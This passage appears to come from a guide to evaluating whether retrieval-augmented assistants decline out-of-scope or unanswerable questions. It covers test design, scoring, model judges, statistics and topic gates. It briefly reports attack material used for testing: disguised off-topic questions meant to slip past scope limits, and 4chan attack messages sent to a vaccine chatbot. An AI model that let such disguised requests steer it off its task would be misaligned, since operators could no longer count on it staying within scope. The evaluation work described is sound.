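One way to check a question's relevance is to have a language model grade it against a description of the assistant's job. Lei and colleagues give their model worked examples. In one, a question about updating a router gets five points for a router company's support assistant. In another, a question about diagnosing diabetes in adults gets three points for an assistant that advises on children's nutrition, because the question is related but out of scope.

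### The closer the question, the less reliable the label

Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, had three people judge questions that were all supposed to be unanswerable. The questions concerned 100 SQuAD paragraphs and came from four sources:

| Source | Really unanswerable | Related to the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SQuAD 2.0) | 83% | 95% |
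| Swapping names and opposites | 78% | 97% |
| UNANSQ, a trained question writer | 56% | 98% |
| CRQDA, a trained question rewriter | 91% | 61% |

CRQDA's labels are the most reliable, but largely because it often produced gibberish. For the three sources of readable questions, 17% to 44% of the questions labelled unanswerable had an answer in the paragraph. The crowdworkers' figure is higher than the 7% that Rajpurkar and colleagues found in their sample, so even careful readers disagree about whether such questions can be answered.

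A question can remain answerable from the passage after a small edit. One passage says that Chopin's father married Justyna Krzyżanowska. The swapping method changed "father" to "mother" and produced "Chopin's mother married who?", which the passage also answers. Another passage gives a video game's North American release date and says the game came out in Japan the following month. Changing "North America" to "Japan" in the question means only that the reader has to add a month.

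In a large collection, the answer may also be in a document that nobody checked. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) examined a common shortcut in tests of RAG systems. The test's makers mark certain documents as containing the answer to each question. If a system's search finds none of them, the evaluator assumes the system has nothing to answer from and should decline.

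Kochergin and Konovalov had language models read the results of four search methods. The answer appeared in 28% of the supposedly useless results from the weakest method and 72% of those from the strongest, because a better search is more likely to find the answer in some other document. For a question about why glucose meters don't react to other sugars, the search missed the marked document but found another with the same explanation, so a system that answered correctly would have lost points.

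The model judges might have been too quick to find answers, so the researchers also showed them documents that the search had found for a different conversation on the same broad subject. One of the two larger judges found an answer in none of these 858 cases, and the other in 35, or 4%. Four smaller judges wrongly found an answer in 7% to 31% of them. The researchers also had a small Qwen model try to answer from the disputed documents of three of the search methods. It got 62% to 67% of the questions right, compared with 1% when it had no documents. The difference between at most 4% for unrelated questions and 28% to 72% for close ones is good evidence that labels are much more reliable for unrelated questions.

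Wrong labels can also make a gate look worse than it is. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) tests gates that learn only from in-scope text. One of them fine-tunes a copy of a language model on that text and compares the probabilities that the copy and the original give to a new input. The researchers set the gate to catch 95% of out-of-scope inputs. With a small Gemma model, it wrongly rejected under 1% of in-scope inputs when the out-of-scope texts came from other datasets, such as film reviews, but 56% for requests in CLINC150.

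When questions closely resemble the text, some of the difficulty comes from how the data is labeled. Shaheen and Mendelson trained another gate to accept business news and reject technology news. The technology stories it most confidently accepted were mostly about company finances, such as one beginning "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales", and could reasonably be called business news. CLINC150 has similar problems. According to *Agentic Clustering*, its label for "my report card was lost help!" is lost bank cards.

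### Writing near-miss questions with a language model

Language models can now write near-miss questions in large numbers. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a single document, in this case a news article of about 300 words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the questions.

1. **Extract claims.** The model lists the article's most important facts, each as a sentence that makes sense on its own.

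2. **Alter them.** A program hides every third claim and asks the model to guess what the missing ones said, without showing it the article. It then does the same with the other two thirds. After three rounds, the list consists of guesses based on earlier guesses, which fit the subject but are mostly not in the article.

3. **Remove the lucky guesses.** The model compares the new claims with the article and the original claims, and deletes any that they support.

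4. **Ask about what is left.** For each remaining claim, the model writes one question of 13 to 18 words.

5. **Filter.** The model checks each question against the article and discards those that it judges answerable.

The method used one article, about American football players' injuries, to produce a question about why the Minnesota Vikings chose Justin Jefferson in the 2020 draft "despite his lack of speed". The article discusses Jefferson and the Vikings but not the draft.

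The researchers made more than 10,000 such questions from 2,000 articles for about $80. People who checked 216 questions, about half of them answerable, agreed with 95% of the labels. The questions are also close to their articles. When five search programs ranked the 2,000 articles by how well they matched each question, they put the article the question was made from first for between 46% and 56% of the questions.

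The method favours questions that mention people, places, organisations or other things absent from the article, because the final filter is instructed to check for them. A question about how much noise the dishwasher makes mentions nothing absent from the manual, so the filter could wrongly discard it as answerable. Many of the questions also assume a made-up claim, such as that Jefferson lacked speed. A system might object to the false claim without detecting that the answer is missing.

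Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues tested six models by giving them each question together with its article. Most of the models had finished training before the articles appeared, so they couldn't recall the answers. The table shows how often three of them made clear that the article didn't answer the question:

| Model | Told to answer from the article | Also shown two examples | Told to reason step by step and to say if there is no answer |
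|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 62% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 81% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 82% | 92% |

All three models are from 2024 or earlier. The instructions mattered as much as the model, and GPT-3.5 improved more than fourfold when given examples of how to respond. The researchers credit step-by-step reasoning for the largest model's 92%, but those instructions also explicitly told the model to say when the article had no answer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

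Newer models have almost mastered an easier kind of near miss. In *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, Brehme and Jatowt (2026) gave models questions along with five passages that resembled the right ones but that another model had judged unhelpful for answering them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) and Gemma 4 31B (2026) recognised that the passages didn't help more than 99% of the time, and the smaller GPT-5 nano did so about 94% of the time. The researchers counted an answer from training knowledge as a failure even if it was correct. Look-alike passages were of middling difficulty in Fu and colleagues' 2023 training experiments, but good models now score too similarly on them for the results to show which is better.

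### Near misses for a whole collection

A RAG system searches thousands of documents, so a question that one article doesn't answer may be answered by another. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) address this by taking their questions, which they call CRUMQs, from recent articles outside the collection.

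A language model first extracts topics from the collection and from sample user requests. A program then fetches up to 200 recent articles on each topic from sources such as Google News and PubMed, and cuts them into chunks. It combines two to six chunks, at least one of them from outside the collection, and a model writes questions that need information from several of them. The collection should contain none of the answer if all the chunks are from outside, and only part of it if some are from inside, which makes the question especially close to being answerable.

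The program checks each question against the collection by retrieving the ten most relevant chunks and asking a model whether they answer it. Final checks remove questions that are badly formed or need fewer reasoning steps than intended. The resulting set has 3,048 questions about two public collections.

RAG systems built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave acceptable replies to only 23% to 28% of the new questions. The researchers also tried questions made with a method that Peng, Choubey and colleagues published in 2024, which asks for simpler facts. Gemini's share of acceptable replies rose to 48% and GPT-4o's to 67%, but GPT-5's stayed at 28%, so the new questions were harder for only two of the three models.

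The check against the collection is weak because it relies on a single search. About a tenth of Dandapani and colleagues' World Bank questions that passed one search failed another. The models also answered between 12% and 19% of the CRUMQs correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training knowledge, but some of the answers may have been in the collection. Brehme and Jatowt object that the method depends on public articles, so it doesn't work for a company whose documents cover its private affairs. Their own test gives the model a fixed set of passages instead of searching the whole collection, which they consider too laborious to check.

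A company can also take a question that its documents answer and delete the answer from them. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) did this with 400 questions from each of three public datasets. The resulting questions fit the collection's subject matter because the collection used to contain their answers. A system that searched partly by meaning declined 77% of them on average, and one that searched for exact combinations of words declined 83%. On one dataset, HotpotQA, the systems still answered 18% and 16% of the questions correctly, respectively. The researchers sensibly count these separately from invented answers, since a correct answer might come from training knowledge or from another copy of the fact left in the collection.

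### Choosing a mixture of distances

Unrelated questions are most informative when a system fails them. If a dishwasher company's assistant names the capital of Mongolia, it has no working restriction on its subject. Few of these questions are wrongly labeled as unanswerable from the text, so even a failure rate of 2% or 3% is worth investigating. A pass proves much less, because a system could pass just by checking whether the question and the text share words.

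When questions closely resemble the text, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. A system that correctly gives the eco programme's water use but declines to give the quick programme's has almost certainly compared the question with the text in some detail. A failure needs checking, because the text may contain the answer after all. If Gautam and colleagues' judges were right about SQuAD 2.0, a perfect system would decline only about 83% of its "unanswerable" questions. Differences between high-scoring systems on such a test mean very little until someone has rechecked the labels.

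Near-miss questions can't replace unrelated ones, even though they are harder. A model might take great care over what the manual says about water but treat a question about television as friendly conversation and answer it. Suppose that two assistants produce these refusal rates:

| | Unrelated questions | Near-miss questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant A** | 98% | 40% | 69% |
| **Assistant B** | 60% | 85% | 72.5% |

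The averages are almost the same, but the assistants need different fixes. Assistant A recognises its subject but answers nearly any question about dishwashers, whether or not the manual covers it, so its developers should work on how it checks answers against the manual. Assistant B follows the manual closely but doesn't reject questions on other subjects, and a filter that screens those out first might be enough. An evaluator can only find this difference by asking both kinds of question, as Dandapani and colleagues did in their audit, and reporting the results separately.

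Forty near-miss questions would be a reasonable addition to the dishwasher test. Half should have a plausible wrong answer in the manual and half should not, so that the evaluator can see whether the assistant relies on answer type. Each should be paired with an in-scope question in nearly the same words, so that the assistant can't do well by declining every question on a topic. For example, one question could ask about the water use of the quick programme and the other about that of the eco programme. Checking the labels of the near-miss questions will take longer than checking those of all the unrelated ones.

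A question's wording and subject can also differ in how closely they resemble the text. Lei and colleagues' disguised questions, for instance, put an unrelated exam question into the language of the assistant's own job, so the wording is close to the text but the subject is still unrelated.

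## How the answers are scored

The simplest result to report is the refusal rate, the share of unrelated questions that a system declines to answer. This figure is misleading on its own, because a system that declined every question would score 100%.

Answerable questions make it possible to detect a system that always declines, because it gets them all wrong. In SQuAD 2.0's test set, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable, so such a system scores 48.9%. Rajpurkar and colleagues used this as a baseline, and their best model in 2018 scored closer to it than to the human score.

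The baseline depends on the mixture of questions. Only a third of SQuAD 2.0's training questions are unanswerable, and the same program would score about 33 on those. A score that averages over both kinds of question is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mixture, and two separate rates are clearer:

refusal rate = unrelated questions declined / unrelated questions asked

acceptance rate = 1 − (in-scope questions declined / in-scope questions asked)

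A system's *false refusal rate* is the share of in-scope questions it declines, so its acceptance rate and false refusal rate add up to 100%.

The acceptance rate counts every reply that isn't a refusal, including wrong answers, so evaluators have to check correctness separately. The two systems that Dandapani and colleagues audited declined fewer than 5% of in-scope questions, but their rates of correct answers ranged from 58.5% to 85.7%.

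Some researchers also report *precision*, the share of a system's refusals that were justified. The dishwasher assistant declined 55 of its 60 unrelated questions and 4 of its 40 in-scope ones, so 55 of its 59 refusals were justified, a precision of 93%. But real customers rarely ask unrelated questions. If only 20 of 1,000 customers' questions were unrelated, the same assistant would correctly decline about 18 of them and wrongly decline about 98 of the other 980. Its precision would be only 16%, so a 10% false refusal rate that looks tolerable in a test could be the assistant's biggest problem in use.

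### Combining the rates into one score

Anyone who wants to rank systems needs a single number. Lei and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate *A* and the refusal rate *R*:

score = 2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*)

The harmonic mean is low whenever either rate is low. A system that declines everything has *A* = 0 and *R* = 100, so it scores 0, whereas the ordinary average would give it 50. A system that answers everything also scores 0.

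Because their test uses both plain and disguised exam questions, *R* is the average of the two refusal rates. Qwen-3 (235B), a large model from 2025, accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions in English and declined 99.32% of the plain exam questions but only 28.70% of the disguised ones. The calculation is:

*R* = (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01

score = 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77

The model that scored 77.77 declined nearly every plain off-topic question but answered more than 70% of the disguised ones. A model that declined 64% of both kinds would get the same score, although it would answer about a third of the plain questions.

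Mistral (24B) scored slightly higher than Qwen-3, at 79.96, for different reasons. It declined 76.44% of the disguised questions but also 27% of the in-scope ones. An operator whose users rarely try to trick the assistant would probably prefer Qwen-3.

Readers can also check a combined score if they have the rates used to calculate it. For Gemma-3 (27B) in Chinese, Lei and colleagues report a score of 22.26, but the score calculated from the rates beside it (79.24, 50.47 and 12.58) is 45.1.

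Peng and colleagues use a weighted average instead. Their joint score is 0.7 times the share of answerable questions that the system answers correctly plus 0.3 times the share of unanswerable requests to which it responds acceptably. They tried several sets of instructions for a RAG system that answered trivia from Wikipedia:

| Instructions | Correct answers | Acceptable responses | Joint score (0.7 and 0.3) | With equal weights |
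|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.0% | 53.2% | 77.6 | 70.6 |
| Strictest | 74.8% | 83.0% | 77.3 | 78.9 |

The two versions are practically tied under the weights Peng and colleagues use, but the strict version is well ahead under equal weights. They say that no weights suit every system and that users should choose their own. Choosing weights means deciding how many lost answers one avoided mistake is worth, and that number depends on what the assistant is for, such as recommending films or explaining medicines.

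### Deciding whether a reply is a refusal

All these formulas require each reply to be labelled first. The easiest method is to search for fixed phrases. Lei and colleagues' instructions give each assistant a sentence to use when a question is out of scope, such as one that begins "I am sorry, I am BankHelper". A program that searches for that sentence will miss refusals worded differently, and it will count a reply as a refusal even if the assistant apologises and then answers.

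A related method is to make the system state whether it will answer. In some of their experiments, Lei and colleagues told the model to begin with "Yes" if it would respond and "No" if it would refuse. This makes the answers easy to label, but it also prompts the model to consider refusing, which a customer's message wouldn't do. The result therefore can't replace a test of the assistant without that instruction.

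Several earlier studies compared the embedding of each reply with those of typical refusals. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reject this method because refusals vary too much. Their *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets for testing whether models recognise unanswerable questions, instead uses a *model judge*, a language model that reads the question and the reply and assigns a label.

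In Peng and colleagues' framework, UAEval4RAG, a model judge labels each reply as answered, unanswered or asking for clarification, following instructions that define the labels and give examples. A second judge decides whether the reply was acceptable, using different criteria for each type of request. If the documents don't contain the answer, the system must either refuse or say so.

Dandapani and colleagues adapted the first judge for their audit. GPT-4o receives only the question and the reply, and outputs "refused", "answered" or "clarification". Kirichenko and colleagues' judge also receives a label for whether the model *should* have declined, with a warning that the label may be wrong. Including the label is questionable because it may bias the judge towards classifying an ambiguous reply as the expected behaviour.

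A judge's instructions are worth reading closely before reuse because they can conflict with the written criteria. Peng and colleagues' criteria accept an outright refusal of a vague question. But their instructions for the judge include the question "Who was the Prime Minister in 1956?" with the reply "I don't know", and mark that reply as unacceptable because the system should have asked which country the user meant.

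### How far judges agree with people

Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand, discussed the ones they disagreed on, and used half of the set to measure how well three judges did. They looked for "abstentions", which include some partial answers and answers with caveats. The last column below follows from the two before it:

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Judge's abstentions that people confirmed | People's abstentions that the judge found | Abstentions counted for every 100 that people found |
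|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% | 80 |

The three judges are almost equally accurate, but they would produce different refusal rates. The smallest misses abstentions about as often as it wrongly reports them, so its errors nearly cancel out. The larger two miss about a quarter of the abstentions and rarely report a false one. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the smallest because it was cheap and missed the fewest abstentions. It was also the least biased for estimating a refusal rate.

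Simple agreement can also flatter a judge, because two people who label replies at random will sometimes agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Dandapani and colleagues had one person relabel 80 replies, of which the judge had labelled 40 "refused" and 40 "answered". The person disagreed with 7 of the "refused" labels and 3 of the "answered" labels, so the two agreed on 70 of 80 replies, or 87.5%. Since the judge's labels were split evenly, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. This is good agreement, but some of the judge's labels may still be wrong.

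Those errors would affect the audit's two systems differently. On the 200 trivia questions, the judge counted 173 refusals from the system built on GPT-5 and 70 from the one built on Apertus, an open Swiss model. If 17.5% of the "refused" labels and 7.5% of the "answered" labels are wrong for both systems, the corrected totals would be about 145 and 68, and the gap would shrink from 51.5 percentage points to about 39. This correction is rough because it rests on only ten disagreements between the judge and one person, but the gap is far too large to be due to the judge's errors.

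False refusals seem harder to label. When Dandapani and colleagues checked replies to in-scope questions, a person agreed with their two judges only 66% and 63% of the time about whether the system had refused. The difficulty may be that some replies fit both labels. In one of the audit's examples, Apertus wrongly said that the documents didn't mention the approval of a project in Sierra Leone, then described other projects there. This could be a refusal, because it says the information is missing, or a wrong answer, because that claim is false. Since the labels are this uncertain, a reported false refusal rate below 5% is only a rough indication.

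People don't always agree with each other either. Three members of Peng and colleagues' team independently labelled 150 replies. Their agreement was 0.76 on whether a reply answered the question, left it unanswered or asked for clarification, and 0.83 on whether the reply was acceptable. Agreement was lower on the first measure, even though the researchers describe it as objective and the second as subjective.

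Agreement can be much higher. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026), three people labelled 300 replies as acceptable or unacceptable and disagreed on only four. They had a short list of acceptable behaviours: refusing outright, pointing out a false assumption, or asking for clarification of an ambiguous question. The short list and the use of only two labels probably helped, though the replies may also have been easier to label.

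A judge can also fail to produce a label. In the audit's separate test with harmful requests, the standard judge returned errors on 47.5% of Apertus's replies because they were too long for it. It flagged 2.19% of all replies as harmful, while a second judge that could process the long ones flagged 12.81%. The lower figure in effect counts the unlabeled replies as safe. An evaluator should report how many replies have no label and not count them as passes.

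### Replies that are hard to label

A reply can decline to answer and then answer anyway. When Dandapani and colleagues asked which character Richard Wilson played in *One Foot in the Grave*, Apertus replied that the documents didn't contain the answer, then gave a made-up name. Their judge labelled this "answered", which is right for a test of whether a system keeps to its text, because the user still got an answer.

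Other schemes can treat mixed replies differently. One example in Peng and colleagues' instructions is a request for the full name and address of Granny in *The Beverly Hillbillies*. The reply gives her name but says that her address isn't available, and it is labelled "unanswered". Another example is a question about when the Battle of Agincourt took place in the 20th century. The reply corrects the mistake and gives the date, 1415, and it is also labelled "unanswered". These labels make sense in a test of whether systems notice false assumptions, but a dishwasher assistant that gave the date of Agincourt would have left its subject, so an evaluator who borrows this judge should replace such examples. A separate label for mixed replies also helps, such as Khoeurn and colleagues' category of hedges.

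GPT-5 returned empty replies to 11.6%, 11.0% and 28.8% of the requests in the audit's three sets of harmful requests. The scoring classed these replies as "ambiguous" in the first two sets and "refused" in the third, so the same behaviour raised the refusal rate only in the third. An empty reply might be a refusal or a technical fault. On in-scope questions, the formula for the acceptance rate counts an empty reply as a success unless the judge labels it a refusal, even though the user gets no answer. The safest course is to ask the question again and, if the reply is still empty, report it in a separate category.

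Dandapani and colleagues count a request for clarification as a refusal. This didn't affect their results, because the judge didn't label any reply from either system as a request for clarification. It would matter in Peng and colleagues' tests, which include deliberately vague questions, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification about a quarter of the time.

When the assistant responds to an unrelated question with a question of its own, the right label depends on what it asks. "Did you mean to ask about your dishwasher?" steers the user back to the subject of the text and is close to a refusal. "Do you mean the original series or the spin-off?" suggests that the assistant is about to answer. The evaluator can check by replying to the assistant's question and labelling its next response.

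If the dishwasher assistant correctly answers from its training knowledge that *Breaking Bad* ran for five seasons, a judge given only the question and the reply will label the reply "answered", just as it would if the number were made up. The evaluator can easily split these failures into correct and incorrect answers using the quiz's answer key.

The answer is harder to label if the assistant says that the manual doesn't cover television but that, as far as it knows, there were five seasons. This could be acceptable under Peng and colleagues' criteria, because the reply admits that the documents lack the information, but it fails under a rule that the assistant must discuss only dishwashers. The evaluator has to choose the rule before looking at the results, since it is tempting to pick the one that makes the system look better.

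### The margin of error for one rate

In the audit, Apertus declined 70 of 200 trivia questions, or 35.0%. Another 200 questions from the same quiz collection would have given a slightly different figure. A *confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values for the rate over the whole collection. Dandapani and colleagues use the *Wilson interval*. For an observed share *p* of *n* questions, it runs from the centre minus the margin to the centre plus the margin, where

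centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the usual 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.35 and *n* = 200, the centre is 0.353 and the margin is 0.066, so the interval runs from 28.7% to 41.8%. If evaluators repeated the procedure many times with new questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The centre is slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate. It equals the rate the evaluator would get by adding about four imaginary questions, two declined and two answered. This adjustment matters little at 35% but a lot near 0% or 100%. If an assistant declines all 40 of its unrelated questions, the simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a margin of zero, even though 40 questions can't prove that the assistant never fails. The Wilson interval runs from 91.2% to 100%.

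The interval covers only the chance involved in drawing the questions, not a judge's mistakes or wrongly labelled questions. It also assumes that the questions are independent, which is reasonable for random trivia but less so for the audit's 496 near-miss questions, which came from only 148 documents. If a system handles one question about a document badly, it may well handle the next one badly too, and the true margin would then be wider than the formula gives.

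### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Suppose the dishwasher company tests an old and a new version of its assistant on the same 200 unrelated questions. The old version declines 180 (90%) and the new one 188 (94%). Their Wilson intervals, 85.1% to 93.4% and 89.8% to 96.5%, overlap, so the company might conclude that the difference could be luck. But this ignores the fact that both versions answered the same questions. The full results might look like this:

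| | New version declines | New version answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version declines** | 178 | 2 |
| **Old version answers** | 10 | 10 |

The two versions behaved the same way on 188 questions. Those questions can't show which is better, so the *McNemar test* uses only the other 12. If the versions were equally good, each of the 12 would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would then be 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096, or 3.9%. This is the test's *p-value*. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 5% as evidence of a real difference, so the new version is probably better.

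The same totals could have come from a different pattern of answers. If the new version had declined 20 questions that the old version answered, and the old version had declined 12 that the new version answered, the refusal rates would still be 94% and 90%. But the p-value would be about 22%, so the difference could easily be luck. An evaluator has to keep the result for every question, because the two refusal rates aren't enough to run the test.

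For the audit's trivia questions, the p-value for the difference between GPT-5 and Apertus was below 10⁻²⁶, which rules out luck in the choice of questions as the explanation. With enough questions, though, even a gap of half a percentage point would produce a tiny p-value, so the size of the gap needs reporting as well.

Evaluators who run many comparisons also need a stricter standard, because 20 independent comparisons between equally good systems have about a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 5%. Dandapani and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction in the part of their audit on politically loaded questions. This correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It raised one of their p-values from 0.0042 to 0.013, which is still below 5%.

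## What a retrieval system does with a question its documents do not cover

A refusal rate shows how often a system declines to answer, but not which part of the system declined or how the system came to answer the other questions. An evaluator can find out by tracing a single question through the system.

Suppose the dishwasher assistant stores its manual as 180 passages, and a customer asks how many seasons *Breaking Bad* had. The system takes the three passages whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the question's. For a question about cleaning the filter, the top similarities might be 0.74, 0.69 and 0.61. For the television question, they might be 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16, from passages about programme lengths, the delay timer and the guarantee. The system returns three passages in both cases because it uses the similarities only to rank them. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in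 *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't hold a page.

The system then puts the three passages and the question into a prompt, usually with an instruction to answer only from the passages. The prompt normally omits the similarity scores, so the language model receives three pages of a dishwasher manual with no warning that they were poor matches. It can easily tell that they aren't about television, but it may still answer from training knowledge or base an answer on the passages even though they don't support one.

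Instructions alone are unreliable when the question is closer to the text. Chen and colleagues told twelve open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. On 300 questions whose passages were insufficient, the models still answered between 40% and 99%, depending on the model. They also refused up to 30% of another 300 questions whose passages were sufficient. Most of the passages were on the right subject, so these figures are weak evidence about unrelated questions such as television trivia. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2025 result from Joren and colleagues, in which the rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones.

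### Where the system could stop the question

An operator can add a check at four points:

| Where the check happens | What it can examine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | The question and a description of the documents | It can't tell whether the documents contain a particular fact |
| After the search | The question, the passages and their similarities | The system has to run a search for every question |
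| In the answering model | The question, the passages and the model's instructions | The system pays for a full model call even when it declines |
| After the answer | All of these and the finished answer | The system has to write a bad answer before it can reject it |

*A2RAG* (2026) describes a simple check that the system runs before it searches. The system measures the similarity between the question and each summary of its documents. If the highest similarity is below a threshold, the system declines to answer.

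According to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, the Protein Data Bank's help desk uses GPT-4.1-mini to label each message as on-topic or off-topic before any search takes place. The filter lets through greetings and questions about depositing structures, validation reports, data formats and the methods of structural biology. That range is wider than the documentation, which has only 183 passages, so a question about a laboratory technique can pass the filter even if no passage covers it. The answering model then has to catch the problem, and it is instructed to admit when the passages are insufficient. The paper gives no error rate for the filter, so it does not show how well these checks work.

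A check that runs before the search has to judge a question without knowing what the search would find. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) describe this problem at the Danish National Encyclopedia, whose assistant declines to answer when its search returns no relevant documents. They trained several kinds of program to predict, from the question alone, which of five search methods it needed. All did badly on real users' questions because the right method depended on what was in the encyclopedia. Near-miss questions pose the same problem, since nothing in "How loud is it?" shows whether the manual gives a noise level. An unrelated question is easier to catch early because its subject is usually enough to identify it.

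Chen and colleagues run their check, RINSE, after the search. It adds up scores for whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model judges the passages sufficient when it reads them together. They tested it on pairs in which only one side had enough evidence. RINSE scored that side higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model, and took about 37 milliseconds per question.

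A simple word count can distinguish unrelated questions from answerable ones. On SQuAD 2.0, Chen and colleagues found that counting how many of a question's words appeared in the passage ranked answerable questions above unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. The same method ranked answerable questions above the dataset's own near-miss questions only 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

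### A gate built from principal components

In a paper first published in 2025 as *Simple Methods Defend RAG Systems Well Against Real-World Attacks*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues present a gate that compares a new question with earlier ones. The operator needs the documents and a set of training questions, some in scope and some not.

1. **Embed the documents.** The embedding model turns each document into a list of 768 numbers, which amounts to a point in a space with 768 dimensions.

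2. **Find the principal components.** These are directions in that space. The first is the direction along which the documents differ most. The second is the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. The researchers keep the first 200.

3. **Choose *m* of the 200.** One way is to take the *m* components along which the documents vary most. The other uses the training questions. For each component, a t-test checks whether the in-scope and out-of-scope questions have different average positions along it, and the gate keeps the *m* components with the lowest p-values.

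4. **Project the question.** If *e* is the question's embedding and *P* is a table with one chosen component in each row, the question's new position is

   *e*′ = *e* *P*ᵀ

   where *P*ᵀ is *P* with its rows and columns swapped. This multiplies the embedding by each component, number by number, and adds up the products, which leaves *m* numbers instead of 768.

5. **Look at the neighbours.** The gate finds all training questions within a radius *r* of the new position and gives the question the label that most of them have. If there are no neighbours, it treats the question as out of scope.

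In a smaller example, embeddings have three dimensions instead of 768, and the two components are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A customer's question has the embedding (0.6, 0.6, 0.5), so its coordinates along the components are 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.84 and 0.5. The radius is 0.2, and three training questions lie within it, at (0.80, 0.45), (0.90, 0.60) and (0.75, 0.40). The first two are in scope and the third is not, so the customer's question passes by two votes to one. If the television question is at (0.10, −0.30) and no training question is within 0.2 of it, the gate rejects it.

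The rule about missing neighbours is useful because nobody can collect training examples of every unrelated subject. It rejects by default any question that is far from everything in training. An ordinary classifier draws a boundary between the two groups, so it assigns even these questions to one of them.

The projection could still place the television question among the in-scope ones. The question may differ from the manual mainly along directions in which the manual's own passages hardly vary, and the largest components leave those directions out. Choosing components by p-value should help, because this method selects directions that separate in-scope questions from out-of-scope ones. In one experiment on COVID-19 questions, only four of the 15 components chosen this way were among the 15 with the most variation.

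Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tried three shapes of neighbourhood: a ball, a cube and a box with a different width in each dimension. They also fed the projected questions to logistic regression, a support vector machine and a Gaussian mixture model, three standard classifiers that have no rule about neighbours.

### Other subjects are easy, and 4chan is not

The first test used questions on 16 subjects, including vaccines, chess, cooking and law. For each subject, the researchers mixed its questions with an equal number from the other subjects, trained the gates on most of this mix and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was mostly between 87% and 98%.

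They then took 201 of the messages from the attack on the vaccine chatbot and labelled each one by hand as in or out of scope. For this test, the out-of-scope training examples were attack messages that GPT-4o had written, as an operator might prepare them before any real attack. The table shows the gates that chose components by variation:

| Gate | Accuracy with questions from other subjects | Accuracy on 201 4chan messages | 4chan messages with any neighbour |
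|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 94.2% | 68.2% | 23.4% |
| Cube | 93.7% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Box | 85.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Logistic regression | 98.1% | 58.2% | – |
| Support vector machine | 98.5% | 59.7% | – |
| Gaussian mixture | 93.7% | 60.7% | – |

Some existing methods did about as well as the new gates on questions from other subjects. ODIN, a method from image recognition that rejects inputs a classifier labels with low confidence, scored 96.6%.

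The two highest scores in the table, both 76.6%, almost certainly come from rejecting every message. None of the 201 messages had a neighbour under the cube or the box, so the rule made both gates reject them all. Such a gate is right whenever the label is "out of scope", so 154 of the messages must have had that label and the other 47 must have been in scope. The paper doesn't state this split, but another result supports the inference. The ball gate with components chosen by p-value found neighbours for only one message and scored 76.1%, or 153 out of 201, as it would if it had wrongly accepted that message.

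If the inference is right, hardly any of the gates were worth using here. The paper reports 13 results on these messages, including one for a more complicated method that fine-tunes a language model to separate the two groups. Ten of the results are worse than rejecting every message, two are the same, and the best is better by one message.

A gate's score also depends heavily on how the test messages are labeled. The researchers ran the same cube and box gates on a larger set of 4chan messages and counted all of them as out of scope. Both gates scored 99.6% because they again rejected nearly everything, and this time every rejection counted as correct.

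The drop from the first test to the second probably has at least two causes. The attackers were writing to a vaccine chatbot, so many of their messages were probably about vaccines and closer to near-miss questions than to unrelated ones. The first test also drew its training and test questions from the same 16 subjects, so the gates had been trained on examples of the kinds of question they had to reject, while a real attacker's messages may not resemble the training data.

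The same thing happens to checks on finished answers. *RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a check that looks for answers the documents don't support. On sources used in its training, the check ranked a bad answer as more suspect than a good one 87.9% of the time. On other sources, it did so 46.6% of the time on average, slightly below chance. Operators should therefore test a check with questions from a source that wasn't used to train it.

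### What the assistant wrote without a gate

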